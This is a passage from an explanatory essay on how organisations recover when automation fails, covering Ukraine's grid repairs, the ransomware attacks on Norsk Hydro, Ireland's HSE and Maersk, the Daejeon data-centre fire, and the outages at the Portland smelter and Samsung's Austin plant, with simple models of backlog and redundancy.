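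The supply of spare equipment has become a limit on repairs, even after heavy stockpiling. Ukrenergo's chief executive said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo builds up emergency equipment reserve three times above standard levels* that the company held three times the standard amount of emergency repair equipment before the winter of 2025–26, but he warned that this might not be enough. In November 2026 the energy analyst Oleksandr Kharchenko said in Telegraf's *Зимой может не хватить оборудования для ремонта энергетики* that he expected the country's reserves to run out within a couple of months, with a real shortage possible by February or March 2027. He said seven or eight months can pass between donors providing money and suppliers signing all the contracts. Manufacturing takes another six to eight months, so new equipment can take more than a year to arrive.

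Crews may need more than a large transformer. Kharchenko said that high-voltage substations cover 12 to 25 hectares and contain many vulnerable parts, including relays, switches and supporting structures. Ukrenergo's chief executive said in October 2026 that Russia, which had previously targeted high-voltage substations and power stations, was now attacking transmission lines directly, according to Mediafax's *Ucraina se grăbește să-și asigure aprovizionarea cu energie înainte de venirea iernii*. Spare parts stocked in response to earlier attacks may therefore be the wrong ones for later repairs.

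Crews have the skill to repair much of this damage but often cannot reach it, because air-raid alerts force them to leave a site for hours at a time. Kharchenko estimated that with about a week of uninterrupted work, they could reduce Kyiv's power cuts to four hours at most. Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity* reports that President Zelenskyy said on 7 November that Ukraine was producing more electricity than it consumed, but could not deliver enough of it to Kyiv and other regions because of damage to substations and power grids. The article also cites a United Nations finding that damage in the previous winter left hundreds of thousands of people without heat and hot water for weeks, in temperatures below −20°C.

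Ukraine has kept its grid partly working for four years under these conditions, with a great deal of foreign help. By January 2026 the European Union had sent nearly 10,000 generators and moved an entire Lithuanian power plant to Ukraine, according to To Vima's *Ουκρανία* (2026). The energy ministry later counted 4,007 pieces of foreign equipment received since the start of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *More than 4,000 units of energy equipment arrive in Ukraine since year-start* (2026), and 39 countries had contributed since the invasion. This help all came from countries whose own grids and factories were working normally.

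Donated machines also need people to install them. Kyiv Independent's *As Ukrainians freeze, donated energy equipment sits unused* (2026) reports that some gas turbines and mobile plants that produce heat and power have stood unconnected for years because local authorities lacked specialists, money or approved plans. Jakub Kucera, who manages assets for a Czech company that runs boiler houses in Ukraine, complained that donors focus on the machine and forget to ask who will install and run it.

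## Returning to paper at Norsk Hydro and in Ireland's health service

A Ukrainian crew that reached a substation in 2015 could restore power by closing a breaker. Factories and hospitals also need information, such as which part a customer ordered or which drugs a patient is taking. Staff lost access to that information in ransomware attacks on the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in March 2019 and Ireland's public health service in May 2021. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts files so that their owner can't read them, and the attackers demand money to restore access. Staff at both organisations went back to paper and manual procedures.

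### Norsk Hydro

The attack began in the early hours of 19 March and affected the whole company worldwide. That day Hydro (2019) announced that it had isolated all its plants and was switching to manual operation "as far as possible".

This worked well in most of the company. In its later summary of the attack, Hydro says that four of its five business areas (bauxite and alumina, primary metal, rolled products and energy) produced at close to normal levels, though with a lot of extra labour. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, presses heated aluminium through shaped dies to make parts such as window frames. Hydro reported in its first-day update that several plants in Extruded Solutions and the rolling business had stopped because they could not connect to their production systems.

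HARBOR Aluminum's *Hydro's extrusion production expected to recover to a 60% rate today* (2019) reported that Extruded Solutions ran at about half its normal rate at the end of the first week. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019) put most of the division at 70 to 80 percent, but its Building Systems unit was still almost at a standstill. Building Systems reached 20 percent the next day and 40 to 50 percent the day after, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*. Hydro reported that by 5 April Building Systems was at about 75 percent and the rest of the division at about 90 percent, with staff still using many workarounds that differed from plant to plant.

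The gap between divisions probably arose because a smelter makes much the same metal every day, while an extrusion plant makes a different shape for each order. Even if the press works, its operators can't use it until they know which die to fit, which alloy to load and how long to cut the pieces. A printed list of orders gives them this information until it goes out of date. After that, somebody has to take new orders by telephone and get them to the right machine.

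Retired workers reportedly returned to some plants to help colleagues with the older methods. Hydro's summary doesn't mention them, so it is unclear how much of the output depended on what they remembered.

Hydro rebuilt its encrypted computers from backups. This left it better placed than the shipping company Maersk, which had lost crucial backups in a 2017 attack. National security authorities and Microsoft also helped, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 21* (2019). Hydro estimated the total cost at around 800 million Norwegian kroner, or roughly $90 million at the time.

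### Ireland's health service

The Health Service Executive (HSE) provides Ireland's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and over 130,000 staff. Its board commissioned an independent review from the consulting firm PwC. The resulting report, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), is the main account of the attack.

Attackers set off the ransomware at about 1 am on Friday 14 May 2021. HSE managers later said it had encrypted 80 percent of their systems. To contain it, the HSE switched off all its computers and disconnected the national health network. Some of the outage was therefore deliberate, as when Ukrainian distributors shut down their control systems. Some hospital staff complained to PwC that the HSE had disconnected national systems without considering how much hospitals depended on them.

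Doctors and nurses lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and the national archive of scans. The HSE also lost payroll, purchasing, email and networked telephones. Staff communicated by mobile phone, old analogue lines, fax and face-to-face meetings instead. Community staff could not see their appointment lists or the contact details needed to cancel appointments.

Wards recorded care with pen and paper. When staff could not find a patient's record, they often started a new one under a temporary number. According to the trade publication The Stack, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. Radiotherapy stopped at all five HSE centres, because paper procedures cannot replace the computers that aim a radiation beam and control its dose.

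Clinicians also needed to know who would be responsible if they made a mistake while working without the usual scans and test results. A week into the attack, the state agency that handles medical claims confirmed that its indemnity scheme still covered them. Sweden's rule on offline card payments similarly settles who bears the risk.

Before the attack, the HSE had prepared for storms, pandemics and terrorism, which bring in more patients but leave the computers running. It had no plan for losing all its IT. Some local recovery instructions were inaccessible because nobody had printed them, and staff had to spend the first days compiling telephone lists and deciding which systems mattered most. In the first week, systems were restored largely according to technical priorities. The HSE did not formally put systems for patient care first until the eleventh day.

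PwC concluded that the services arguably best able to keep treating patients were those that still relied on paper records. These services had never automated, so they had no fallback to rehearse. PwC nevertheless took this as a sign of how much the health service needed to modernise, and wanted the HSE to build resilience into new systems. PwC also advised organisations to define workarounds for a total loss of IT lasting up to several weeks.

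### The attackers' key

The Irish government and the HSE refused to pay the ransom. Six days after the attack, the attackers nevertheless posted a link to a tool that would decrypt the files. A firm working for the HSE checked that it worked, took it apart and built a more stable version. Even with that tool, restoration took months, as PwC's figures show:

| Time since the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications restored | Community applications restored | Business applications restored |
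|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 48% | 40% | 64% |
| Two months | 94% | 85% | 94% | 79% |
| Three months | 100% | 95% | 98% | 91% |

By 21 September, more than four months after the attack, the HSE had recovered 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. Technicians had to decrypt and clean each computer, and every system had to meet security requirements before rejoining the network.

PwC could not say whether the HSE would have recovered fully without the key. It thought recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer and that the HSE would have lost a significant amount of data. The HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically and had designed its backup system to restore one system at a time, which is reasonable for ordinary faults but poorly suited to the loss of thousands of servers overnight.

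The attackers could also have done more damage. PwC noted that they used well-known techniques, did not target medical devices and did not destroy data on a large scale. The COVID-19 vaccination system, which ran in the cloud, escaped encryption. The attackers themselves supplied the decryption key, which was the most useful tool for the repair. Ireland's recovery is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the cause of a failure kept interfering with repairs.

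### Why paper is slower

Staff in the emergency department, the pharmacy and the laboratory can all open a computer record at once, but a paper chart is in only one place, so somebody has to carry it, copy it or read it out over the telephone. Each step takes staff away from patients and gives them another chance to misread a dose or attach a result to the wrong person.

The new paper chart also starts out blank. A patient's allergies and earlier test results are on the inaccessible server, so staff have to ask the patient, who may be unconscious or not remember. Some information never existed on paper. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients*, a review of press coverage, describes a 2019 attack that locked an Alabama hospital out of its computers for eight days and left staff unable to monitor fetal heartbeats. A lawsuit alleged that this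 contributed to a baby's death.

A nurse who trained after her hospital installed computers may never have filled in a paper drug chart and may not know which copy goes to the pharmacy. Older colleagues can show her, but that leaves them less time for their own patients. Bainbridge worried about the same lack of manual experience among younger operators in process plants.

If work arrives faster than people can do it on paper, it piles up. Suppose that a units of work arrive each day, staff can complete p on paper and n with computers, and the outage lasts T days. The backlog at the end is (a − p)T, and clearing it takes

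(a − p)T / (n − a)

days. A laboratory that receives 1,000 samples a day but can process only 600 by hand will have a backlog of 4,000 after ten days. If its normal capacity is 1,100, it can clear only 100 extra samples a day and will need another forty days to catch up. A service that normally runs close to full capacity therefore takes a long time to recover from even a short outage.

Staff must also enter the paper records into the computers afterwards. In December 2021, almost seven months after the Irish attack, the HSE was still matching temporary records to patients' existing ones. Within the first week, it had identified a risk of burnout among the people handling the response, and it introduced staff rotas.

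Hospitals can limit the backlog by turning patients away, which reduces a. That protects the patients already inside, but those turned away need care elsewhere.

### What happened to patients

The best measurements come from the United States. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In an earlier version, McGlave and colleagues identified 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They compared each attacked hospital, before and after the attack, with others in the same state but outside its local market. As a check, they also compared it with hospitals attacked later.

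Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) reproduces the published abstract, which contains the final results. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 percent.

The earlier version reports that ambulance arrivals at the hospitals fell by 26 percent and revenue from outpatient imaging by 44 percent. The number of clinicians providing care did not change compared with other hospitals, so the lost capacity was probably due more to missing systems and slower work than to missing staff.

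The effect on deaths is less certain than the effect on volume. McGlave and colleagues found that the in-hospital death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, or about 21 percent, relative to other hospitals in the same state, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Relative to hospitals attacked later, it rose by 1.2 points, or 36 percent, which would mean about one extra death for every 83 patients. Neither comparison showed a similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon afterwards. However, the increase was larger in the 31 most severe attacks, at 36 to 55 percent, as one would expect if the outages caused it.

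Averages can also hide harm to patients who need treatment within minutes. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 published studies from 13 countries, identified two groups at particular risk: people with emergencies such as strokes and cardiac arrests, and people whose treatment depends heavily on computers, including cancer patients. In one case it cites, the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent at hospitals near one that was attacked. Cardiac arrests are rare, so this figure must rest on few patients, but it suggests that an outage at one hospital can affect others whose own computers still work.

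### If suppliers, banks and other hospitals had failed too

Nearby hospitals took in almost all the emergency patients displaced by the American attacks, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at those hospitals. This is reassuring about single attacks, but it depends on nearby hospitals having working computers and spare capacity.

Suppose that a fraction f of a region's equally sized hospitals fail together, that each loses a fraction v of its capacity, and that the others can treat a fraction s more patients than usual. The others can take everyone only if

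fv ≤ (1 − f)s, or equivalently f ≤ s / (v + s).

If failed hospitals lose 20 percent of their capacity and the others have 5 percent to spare, the region can cope until a fifth of its hospitals have failed. When a third have failed, about half of the displaced patients have nowhere to go. Distance makes the shortage worse in rural areas. According to *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024), the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times farther away for attacked rural hospitals than for urban ones.

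A third is a realistic number, since Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals during the faulty software update of July 2024. They measured disrupted internet services, not lost capacity or deaths, and many of those hospitals may have lost much less than a fifth of their capacity. Even so, the update affected more than four times as many hospitals in a day as the 74 ransomware attacks had in six years.

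Ireland came closer to a general failure because its whole public health system lost its national IT at once. Differences between hospitals helped, since some ran partly on paper and one had detected the attackers two days early and blocked them. A more uniform and better integrated service would have left patients with fewer alternatives.

Work kept going on paper could still stop if suppliers failed. A ward can order blood or antibiotics by telephone, but the order helps only if the supplier can find the stock and deliver it. Straw and colleagues report that the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which processes blood tests for London hospitals, led to 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death. The hospitals still had their own computers. If many suppliers failed together, a hospital's endurance time would depend on the stock in its storerooms, and working on paper could do little to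 extend it.

Both organisations also had problems with their own payroll systems. If the banks are working, an employer can repeat last month's payments and correct the errors later. If the banks were down as well, staff and suppliers would have to work on credit. Many would probably do so for a week or two, particularly in a hospital, but they would still need a way to buy food and the fuel to get to work.

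Outside specialists would be in short supply too. The HSE had help from the army, the police, the national cybersecurity centre and companies, some of which worked for free, but its staff still spent significant time explaining the health service to them. If thousands of organisations needed the same specialists at once, most would have to rebuild their computers with their own IT staff. The HSE had about 350 IT staff for more than 4,500 servers and 70,000 other devices.

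## Rebuilding Maersk after its backups were destroyed

In June 2017, the Danish shipping company Maersk had no practical way to decrypt its machines, and it had lost every connected copy of a system that the rest of its network depended on. Hydro had rebuilt its computers from backups, and Ireland's health service got a decryption key from its attackers. At the time of the attack, Maersk managed 76 ports and 800 ships, nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, according to *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), a Columbia University case study based largely on press reports.

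NotPetya was malware designed to destroy data, though it displayed a ransom note. It reached Maersk on 22 June through an update to M.E.Doc, a program its Ukrainian office used for tax returns, and activated five days later. The day before it activated, an administrator with rights over the whole network logged in to the server running M.E.Doc, and the malware stole those rights. It infected 55,000 computers in seven minutes, Maersk's technology chief Adam Banks said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*. It destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 of 6,200 servers. Banks guessed that it would have reached only 400 to 500 machines if administrators had held such rights only for limited periods.

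Maersk's IT staff had already planned and budgeted for a security redesign of the global network. Steinberg and colleagues report that it never went ahead because executives' pay did not depend on it.

### Why 150 copies were not a backup

A domain controller is a server that keeps the list of a network's users, computers and permissions. When an employee logs in, or one server requests data from another, the controller checks the requester's identity and decides whether to allow access. If every controller is gone, employees may be unable to reach a server even if its data is intact.

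Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, which constantly synchronised with one another. An employee added to one soon appeared on the rest, and if a controller broke, technicians could restore it from any of the others. This protects well against a burnt-out disk, but it depends on at least one controller surviving, and the malware disabled every controller it could reach. The malware needed only the permanent connection between the machines, not the synchronisation. BTW Media distinguishes replication, which keeps another live copy ready to take over, from backup, which lets an organisation return to an earlier state after losing all live copies.

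Maersk had backups for most of its other servers, but the index to them was on an infected machine, Banks recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. The recovery team also could not easily use the data without a domain controller.

### The copy that happened to be offline

One controller survived because a power cut had disconnected it from the network before the attack. Steinberg and colleagues say it was in Ghana. In their account, the office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague, who flew to Britain with it. But Banks says the controller was in Lagos, Nigeria, and that the company's jet collected the hard drive and the local administrator. Andy Powell, who was Maersk's head of security when he spoke about the attack, also named Lagos in The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest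 shipping conglomerate in 2017*. In all three accounts, the controller survived because of the power cut, and nobody had planned to keep a copy offline.

Powell called the Lagos copy the only reason Maersk could recover, according to Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. But Banks, who led the recovery, said it saved up to four weeks. Banks's account is more plausible, since staff could presumably have rebuilt the list of users and permissions from other records, though more slowly.

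The luck may not have been extraordinary. If 150 controllers are in separate offices, and each is independently offline for a fraction d of the time, the chance that at least one is offline at a given moment is

1 − (1 − d)¹⁵⁰.

If each office loses its connection for about 44 hours a year, d is 0.5 percent and the chance is 53 percent. If each loses it for only nine hours a year, the chance falls to 14 percent. A company whose offices all had reliable electricity would therefore have been less likely to find a surviving copy.

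### The rebuild

According to Banks's timeline in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*, his team designed a more secure installation of Windows and retrieved the surviving copy in the first three days. By the ninth day they had rebuilt the directory of users and prepared 2,000 laptops. They restored all global applications within two weeks and rebuilt all the laptops within four. Powell thought rebuilding the directory should have taken 24 hours.

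Ti Insight quotes Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as saying at the World Economic Forum that the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, work that would normally take six months. This is hard to reconcile with Banks's figure of 2,000 laptops by day nine, so the ten days probably cover the core of the network. Full recovery took nearly two months according to Steinberg and colleagues, and three months according to Banks.

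The cost is also uncertain. Maersk estimated the financial impact at $250 million to $300 million in its third-quarter results, which are reproduced in CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*. In 2019, Banks put the cost at $350 million, and Idaho National Laboratory attributes $30 million of that to recovery. In 2025, he said it was $700 million, excluding lost revenue. The company's published figure is the best documented, but it leaves out losses to truckers and customers.

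Most of the resources for the rebuild came from outside the company. Maersk bought laptops from high-street shops and borrowed cloud engineers from companies that had escaped the attack. At first Banks planned to send the new Windows installation to offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough of them. Instead, he used the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to deliver it to their local offices for copying. He said that 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM reinforced his team of 2,000. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* mentions a team of just over 130 of its own staff, so he may have been counting everyone who helped in any way.

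NotPetya hit about 7,000 companies, by Banks's count. When he phoned the head of Microsoft, he learned that others had already called that day. Maersk could still get enough help because most of the world's computers were working, and the malware was a fixed program that could not adapt to the repairs.

### Moving containers without records

Maersk had no plan for losing all its IT. Its ships sailed normally throughout, but staff at 17 of its 76 terminals no longer knew what was in the containers or where to send them. They had to check containers by hand, especially for urgent medicines, and find temporary power for refrigerated ones. After a pause of several days, employees at the affected ports began to keep paper records and take orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts.

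Snabe said that shipping volume fell by only 20 percent and that staff handled the other 80 percent manually. That is a remarkable result for improvised work, but the figure probably overstates what they achieved, because many containers must already have been at sea when the attack began. Customers stayed away for longer than the ten days he described. Maersk Line's volumes fell by 2.5 percent in the third quarter, while the world container market grew by 5 percent.

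Banks credited the authorities with some of the success. For four weeks, ports let Maersk move goods without customs clearance and file the paperwork later, and 95 percent of containers arrived on time. The workaround therefore needed officials who would suspend a rule and whose own offices still functioned.

The terminals recovered at different speeds. Maasvlakte II in Rotterdam was Maersk's fully automated flagship, while the terminal at Elizabeth, New Jersey, relied more on people. Transport Topics' *APM Terminal Cyber Attack Costs Drivers Time, Wages* gives the dates for Elizabeth, and Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) gives those for Los Angeles. NL Times' *Ransomware-hit Rotterdam port terminal reopens; Few Dutch businesses claim damages* (2017) and Fortune (2017) give the dates for Rotterdam.

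| Terminal | Closed | Service on reopening |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth, New Jersey | 27–29 June | Partial and manual from 30 June; manual until 6 July |
| Older Rotterdam terminal | 27–29 June | Export deliveries by truck only, from 30 June |
| Pier 400, Los Angeles | 27 June–1 July | Gradual increase in cargo operations |
| Maasvlakte II, Rotterdam | 27 June to about 2 July | Import deliveries from 3 July |

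Other reports differ on some of these dates. Fox Business reported that Los Angeles was delivering imports from 30 June, and The Maritime Executive's *APM-Run Terminal May Have Had Cyber Loopholes* (2017) says both Rotterdam terminals were closed for a week. Maersk's chief executive told investors that affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, which is shorter than any closure in the table.

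By the dates in the table, Maasvlakte II stayed closed about twice as long as Elizabeth. Its automation is a likely reason. Elizabeth's staff worked by hand for about a week while technicians repaired the computers, whereas Maasvlakte II seems to have waited for its software. But The Maritime Executive blames the Rotterdam closures on missing records of who owned the cargo and where it was going, which would have hampered a terminal with ordinary cranes too. The difference was only about three days because the cranes were undamaged and the software came back quickly. A terminal without a manual mode, like other machines that people cannot run by hand, cannot restart until its software is repaired.

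### The Daejeon fire

An accidental fire in September 2025 took down many of the South Korean government's computer systems. The government runs about 1,600 systems from three sites, and roughly 40 percent of them were at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon. On 26 September a lithium battery exploded there while workers were replacing batteries in the backup power supply. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours and destroyed 96 systems, and another 551 at the site went down. The national system for reporting infectious diseases stopped working, as did the mobile passes that officials used to enter a government building in Seoul.

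Only 28 of the 647 systems had a second server ready to take over, and none of those 28 was among the 96 that burned, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. BEST Magazine reports that, according to a ministry source, 95 of the destroyed systems had backup data. Technicians therefore had the data but needed new machines to run the systems.

The exception was G-Drive, where each official could store up to 30 gigabytes of work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no second copy. The ministry source said it was too large to back up. That is doubtful, since 43 hard drives of 20 terabytes each could hold all of it. Keeping the copy up to date, though, would have taken more equipment and staff.

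Officials first expected to restore the 96 destroyed systems in two to three weeks, according to Asia Business Daily's *As of the morning of the 29th, 47 out of 647 systems*. Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident* reports that 357 systems were running again after three weeks, out of a total that officials had raised to 709. They had restored 77.5 percent of the systems in the most important category and about 41 percent of those in the least important. By 23 October, nearly four weeks after the fire, 450 systems were running, according to W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025).

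The other two sites were far enough from the fire to continue providing some services. Maersk's offices were on different continents, but distance had not protected them because they shared a network.

### Why more copies may not help

The earlier formula for separate groups of survivors, r + (1 − r)qⁿ, also gives the chance of losing every copy of some data. In this case, n is the number of copies, q is the chance that any one copy fails independently, and r is the chance that a shared cause, such as malware or a fire, destroys them all. If q is 1 in 100 and r is 1 in 1,000, the chance of total loss is about 1.1 percent with one copy and 0.11 percent with two. A third copy reduces it only to 0.1001 percent, and 147 more would barely change it. An engineer who ignored the shared cause would put the risk with three copies at one in a million, which is about a thousand times too low.

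An offline copy reduces the risk much more because the shared fault cannot reach it. Even if it is unusable one time in ten, perhaps because nobody has tested it, adding it to the three connected copies cuts the risk to about 0.01 percent. Keeping an offline copy of a user directory takes little more than a hard drive and someone to look after it, unlike keeping a physical spare such as a grid transformer.

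Using a mix of software can also help. NotPetya attacked Windows, so Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes and central data storage escaped infection even though they were connected to the network.

An offline copy goes out of date. The weekly rotation that Banks recommended for disconnecting backups could lose up to a week of changes. A list of employees and their permissions is nearly as good a week later, but a week-old list of container locations is much less useful, and staff would still have to walk around the terminal to find out where everything was.

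## Plants and machines that people cannot run by hand

Maersk's automated terminal at Maasvlakte II seems to have had no manual mode, and many machines also lack one. Some need control that is faster than human reactions or finer than human hands can manage. Others handle more work than the available staff could, or have no controls that a person can reach. The reason affects recovery because it determines what could replace the automation. For example, a company can fit a handwheel if one is missing, but no training would enable a person to control a machine that needs a response within a thousandth of a second.

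### Speed and precision

Just after midnight on 1 December 2016, a power line broke in the Australian state of Victoria and cut the main electricity link to neighbouring South Australia. The *Final Report* (2017) of the Australian Energy Market Operator, which manages the grid there, describes what happened next. The frequency of South Australia's grid, normally 50 hertz, fell at about 1.2 hertz per second. The rules required it to stay above 47 hertz, and at that rate it would have reached the limit in two and a half seconds, barely enough time for a dispatcher to read the alarm. Relays automatically cut off about 190 megawatts of demand, and the frequency was back in its normal range after 11.5 seconds.

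A second link, Murraylink, kept supplying South Australia throughout. It carries direct current, and a power-electronic converter at each end changes this to or from the alternating current that the grid uses. Each converter switches transistors more than a thousand times a second, in step with the grid. An operator can choose how much power the link carries or turn it off, but nobody could do the switching by hand. Solar farms and batteries also connect through converters, so grids that add more of them depend more on this kind of automatic control.

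Some aircraft also cannot be flown without computers. NASA's X-29, an experimental jet that first flew in 1984, was so unstable that its computers adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second. If an error in the angle of the nose doubled every 0.15 seconds and a pilot took 0.45 seconds to respond, the error would grow eightfold before the pilot acted. The designers therefore backed up the three digital computers with analogue ones instead of a manual mode. A software bug that disabled all three digital computers would not affect the analogue circuits, which could keep the aircraft flying.

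Chip manufacturing requires too much precision to be done by hand. Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, can make chips with gate sizes from 14 to 65 nanometres, according to the technology news site Verdict. A human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres wide. Machines use light to print patterns on discs of silicon called wafers, and they must align each layer with the ones beneath it to within nanometres. Nobody has ever done this by hand at this scale, so there is no older method to return to.

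If only the plant's vehicles failed, workers could perhaps move wafers by hand, though at a much lower rate. Roughly 700 vehicles carry the wafers on about 13 miles of rail, according to a local news article reproduced by UC Davis. Workers in older chip factories carried wafers between machines in boxes. Manual transport would not help if the printing machines had also stopped.

### Replacing a card network with clerks

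Clerks once approved card payments by telephone, so a person can do each step of the work. What prevents a return to this method is the number of payments. If x transactions arrive every second and each takes a clerk t seconds, the number of clerks needed at any moment is

N = xt.

Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports 257.5 billion transactions processed on its networks in the year to September 2025, an average of about 8,165 per second. If a clerk needed two minutes to answer the telephone, find the account, check the balance and write down the purchase, Visa would need about 980,000 clerks on duty at any moment. Staffing those positions around the clock with people who work 40 hours a week would take 4.2 times as many, or about 4.1 million.

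Visa's *Operational Performance Data* (2026) gives 274.8 billion transactions for the year to June 2026, which raises the requirement to about 1.05 million clerks on duty and 4.4 million employed. At the current growth rate of 9 percent a year, Visa would have to put more than 90,000 extra clerks on duty every year to keep the fallback adequate. These figures are averages, so a Saturday before Christmas would need more clerks. The two minutes per transaction is an assumption, but even at 30 seconds Visa would need more than a million employees for this task.

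In a long emergency, governments could conceivably find four million workers, but giving each clerk up-to-date account balances would be harder. Without them, two clerks could approve spending the same money at two different shops. Only a few people can consult a paper ledger at once, and a million telephone lines would need working exchanges.

A more practical fallback reduces the number of checks, as Sweden's offline card payments do. People could also make fewer purchases, for example by buying food once a week. With a fifth as many purchases, the same two-minute check would need about 210,000 clerks on duty instead of more than a million. High volume is therefore a weaker obstacle than high speed. Society can often manage with fewer transactions, but a converter does not work if it switches a fifth as often.

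Operators also used to connect telephone calls by hand, plugging cords into a switchboard. Modern exchanges send calls as streams of data and have no sockets for an operator to use, so even a country with enough volunteer operators would first have to build switchboards and run wires to them.

### Missing controls

People could run some machines by hand if the designers had included manual controls. Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway normally drive themselves and have no separate driver's cab, but a member of staff can unlock a control panel at the front and drive from there. A driverless train without such a panel would have to wait to be repaired or towed.

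Goods in robotic warehouses are hard to reach by hand. In those of the British online grocer Ocado, plastic bins stand in deep stacks, packed into a grid with no aisles, and robots travel along the top to lift them out. To reach a bin at the bottom of a stack, a worker would have to get onto the grid and remove every bin above it, and would need the software's records to know which stack to empty. In an ordinary warehouse, workers with a printed list can walk to the right shelf.

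Designers can avoid these problems far more cheaply than they can overcome the limits of human reactions. A locked panel adds little to the price of a train. Aisles are more expensive because they take up space that would otherwise hold stock. The owner has to decide on either before construction, because adding aisles to a finished robotic warehouse would mean taking much of it apart.

### The Portland aluminium smelter, 2016

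The line that broke in Victoria also supplied an aluminium smelter at Portland, on the state's coast. The smelter was drawing 473 megawatts, and its other line was out of service for maintenance that the plant had arranged. When the line broke, the smelter drew its power from South Australia, whose grid might not have been able to support it, until an automatic scheme disconnected it after about 400 milliseconds. AEMO found that all the protection and control schemes had operated correctly, so the damage that followed did not result from an automation failure.

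A smelter makes aluminium in large steel boxes called cells, connected in a long electrical series called a potline. Each cell contains a bath of molten salt, mostly a mineral called cryolite, at about 960°C. Workers or machines feed in alumina, a powder refined from ore, which dissolves in the bath. A strong electric current separates out liquid aluminium, which collects at the bottom. The current also keeps the cell hot. The bath is normally only slightly above its freezing point, so it begins to solidify within minutes if the current stops. The aluminium stays liquid for longer because its melting point is 660°C.

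The endurance time of a cell depends on how much heat it can release before it is solid and how fast it loses that heat. If H is the heat released and P is the rate of loss,

E = H / P.

Suppose a cell contains six tonnes of bath, which releases about 500 kilojoules per kilogram as it freezes, or 3,000 megajoules in all. If the cell loses heat at 300 kilowatts, the bath will be solid in a little under three hours. These are round numbers rather than Portland's own figures, and heat from the metal and the lining would extend the time. Smelters generally have only a few hours before they start to lose cells.

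Restoring the current may not melt a frozen cell, because solid bath barely conducts electricity. Workers may have to break out the solid material with pneumatic drills, heat the cell separately and pour in molten bath from cells that are still running. Cooling can also crack the lining, which they then have to rebuild.

The grid operator had power available for Portland after 3 hours and 14 minutes, but staff at the smelter said several times that they were not ready for it. The smelter accepted power 4 hours and 31 minutes after the fault. AEMO's report does not explain the delay. Staff may have needed to check the cells before sending current through them, and this manual work to restart safely would have used up some of the little time they had. Alcoa, the smelter's operator, said the outage lasted more than five hours, perhaps because the potlines took time to return to full current.

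South Australian customers who lost power in the same fault had it back within 89 minutes and could carry on as before, but Alcoa's Portland smelter could not. Judd (2016), in *Alcoa Portland to run at one-third capacity*, reported that Alcoa had shut down one of the smelter's two potlines and that about 23 percent of the second was out of circuit. The surviving cells were hard to keep stable, as Alcoa had warned in Mining Weekly's *Power outage shuts potline at Alcoa’s Portland smelter*. Three weeks later the plant was still running at less than 30 percent of capacity, according to Mining Weekly's *Alcoa says Australia aluminium smelter running at 30% capacity*.

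Alcoa began the restart in January 2017, after reaching a deal with the state and federal governments, and had the smelter back at full capacity by October, as Mining Weekly's *Portland back to full capacity* reports. Less than six hours without power had led to about ten months of reduced output. Press reports put the public support at about A$30 million from the federal government and about A$200 million from Victoria. This money was also meant to keep the smelter open for several years, as its future had been in doubt before the outage.

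No number of extra workers could have supplied 473 megawatts by hand. But a smelter can survive the loss of its computers if the current keeps flowing, as Norsk Hydro's smelters did in 2019. An automation failure is much more serious if it also cuts the smelter's power. The assumption that the equipment is intact may then be true on the first evening but no longer true by the next morning.

Portland also had some live cells to help restart the others, and it could get help from companies whose plants were running. If every smelter in a region froze, the first cells would have to start without molten bath from a neighbour, which is possible but slower. A country can wait months for new aluminium if it has stocks and scrap. Molten glass can also harden in a furnace and damage it, and a long glass shortage would eventually affect medicines that need vials.

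### Samsung's chip plant in Austin, 2021

Samsung's Austin plant stopped in mid-February 2021, during the Texas power failure. According to The Korea Times (2021), the state government ordered chipmakers to halt operations. Power and water soon returned, but Samsung had restored only 90 percent of production by 31 March, about six weeks after the shutdown. Operations were normal again from 1 April, according to Fierce Electronics' *Samsung reports 15% semi profit drop, warns on smartphones*. The stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 billion to 400 billion won, which the trade publication DCD converts to $270 million to $360 million. That is roughly $4,000 to $5,000 per affected wafer.

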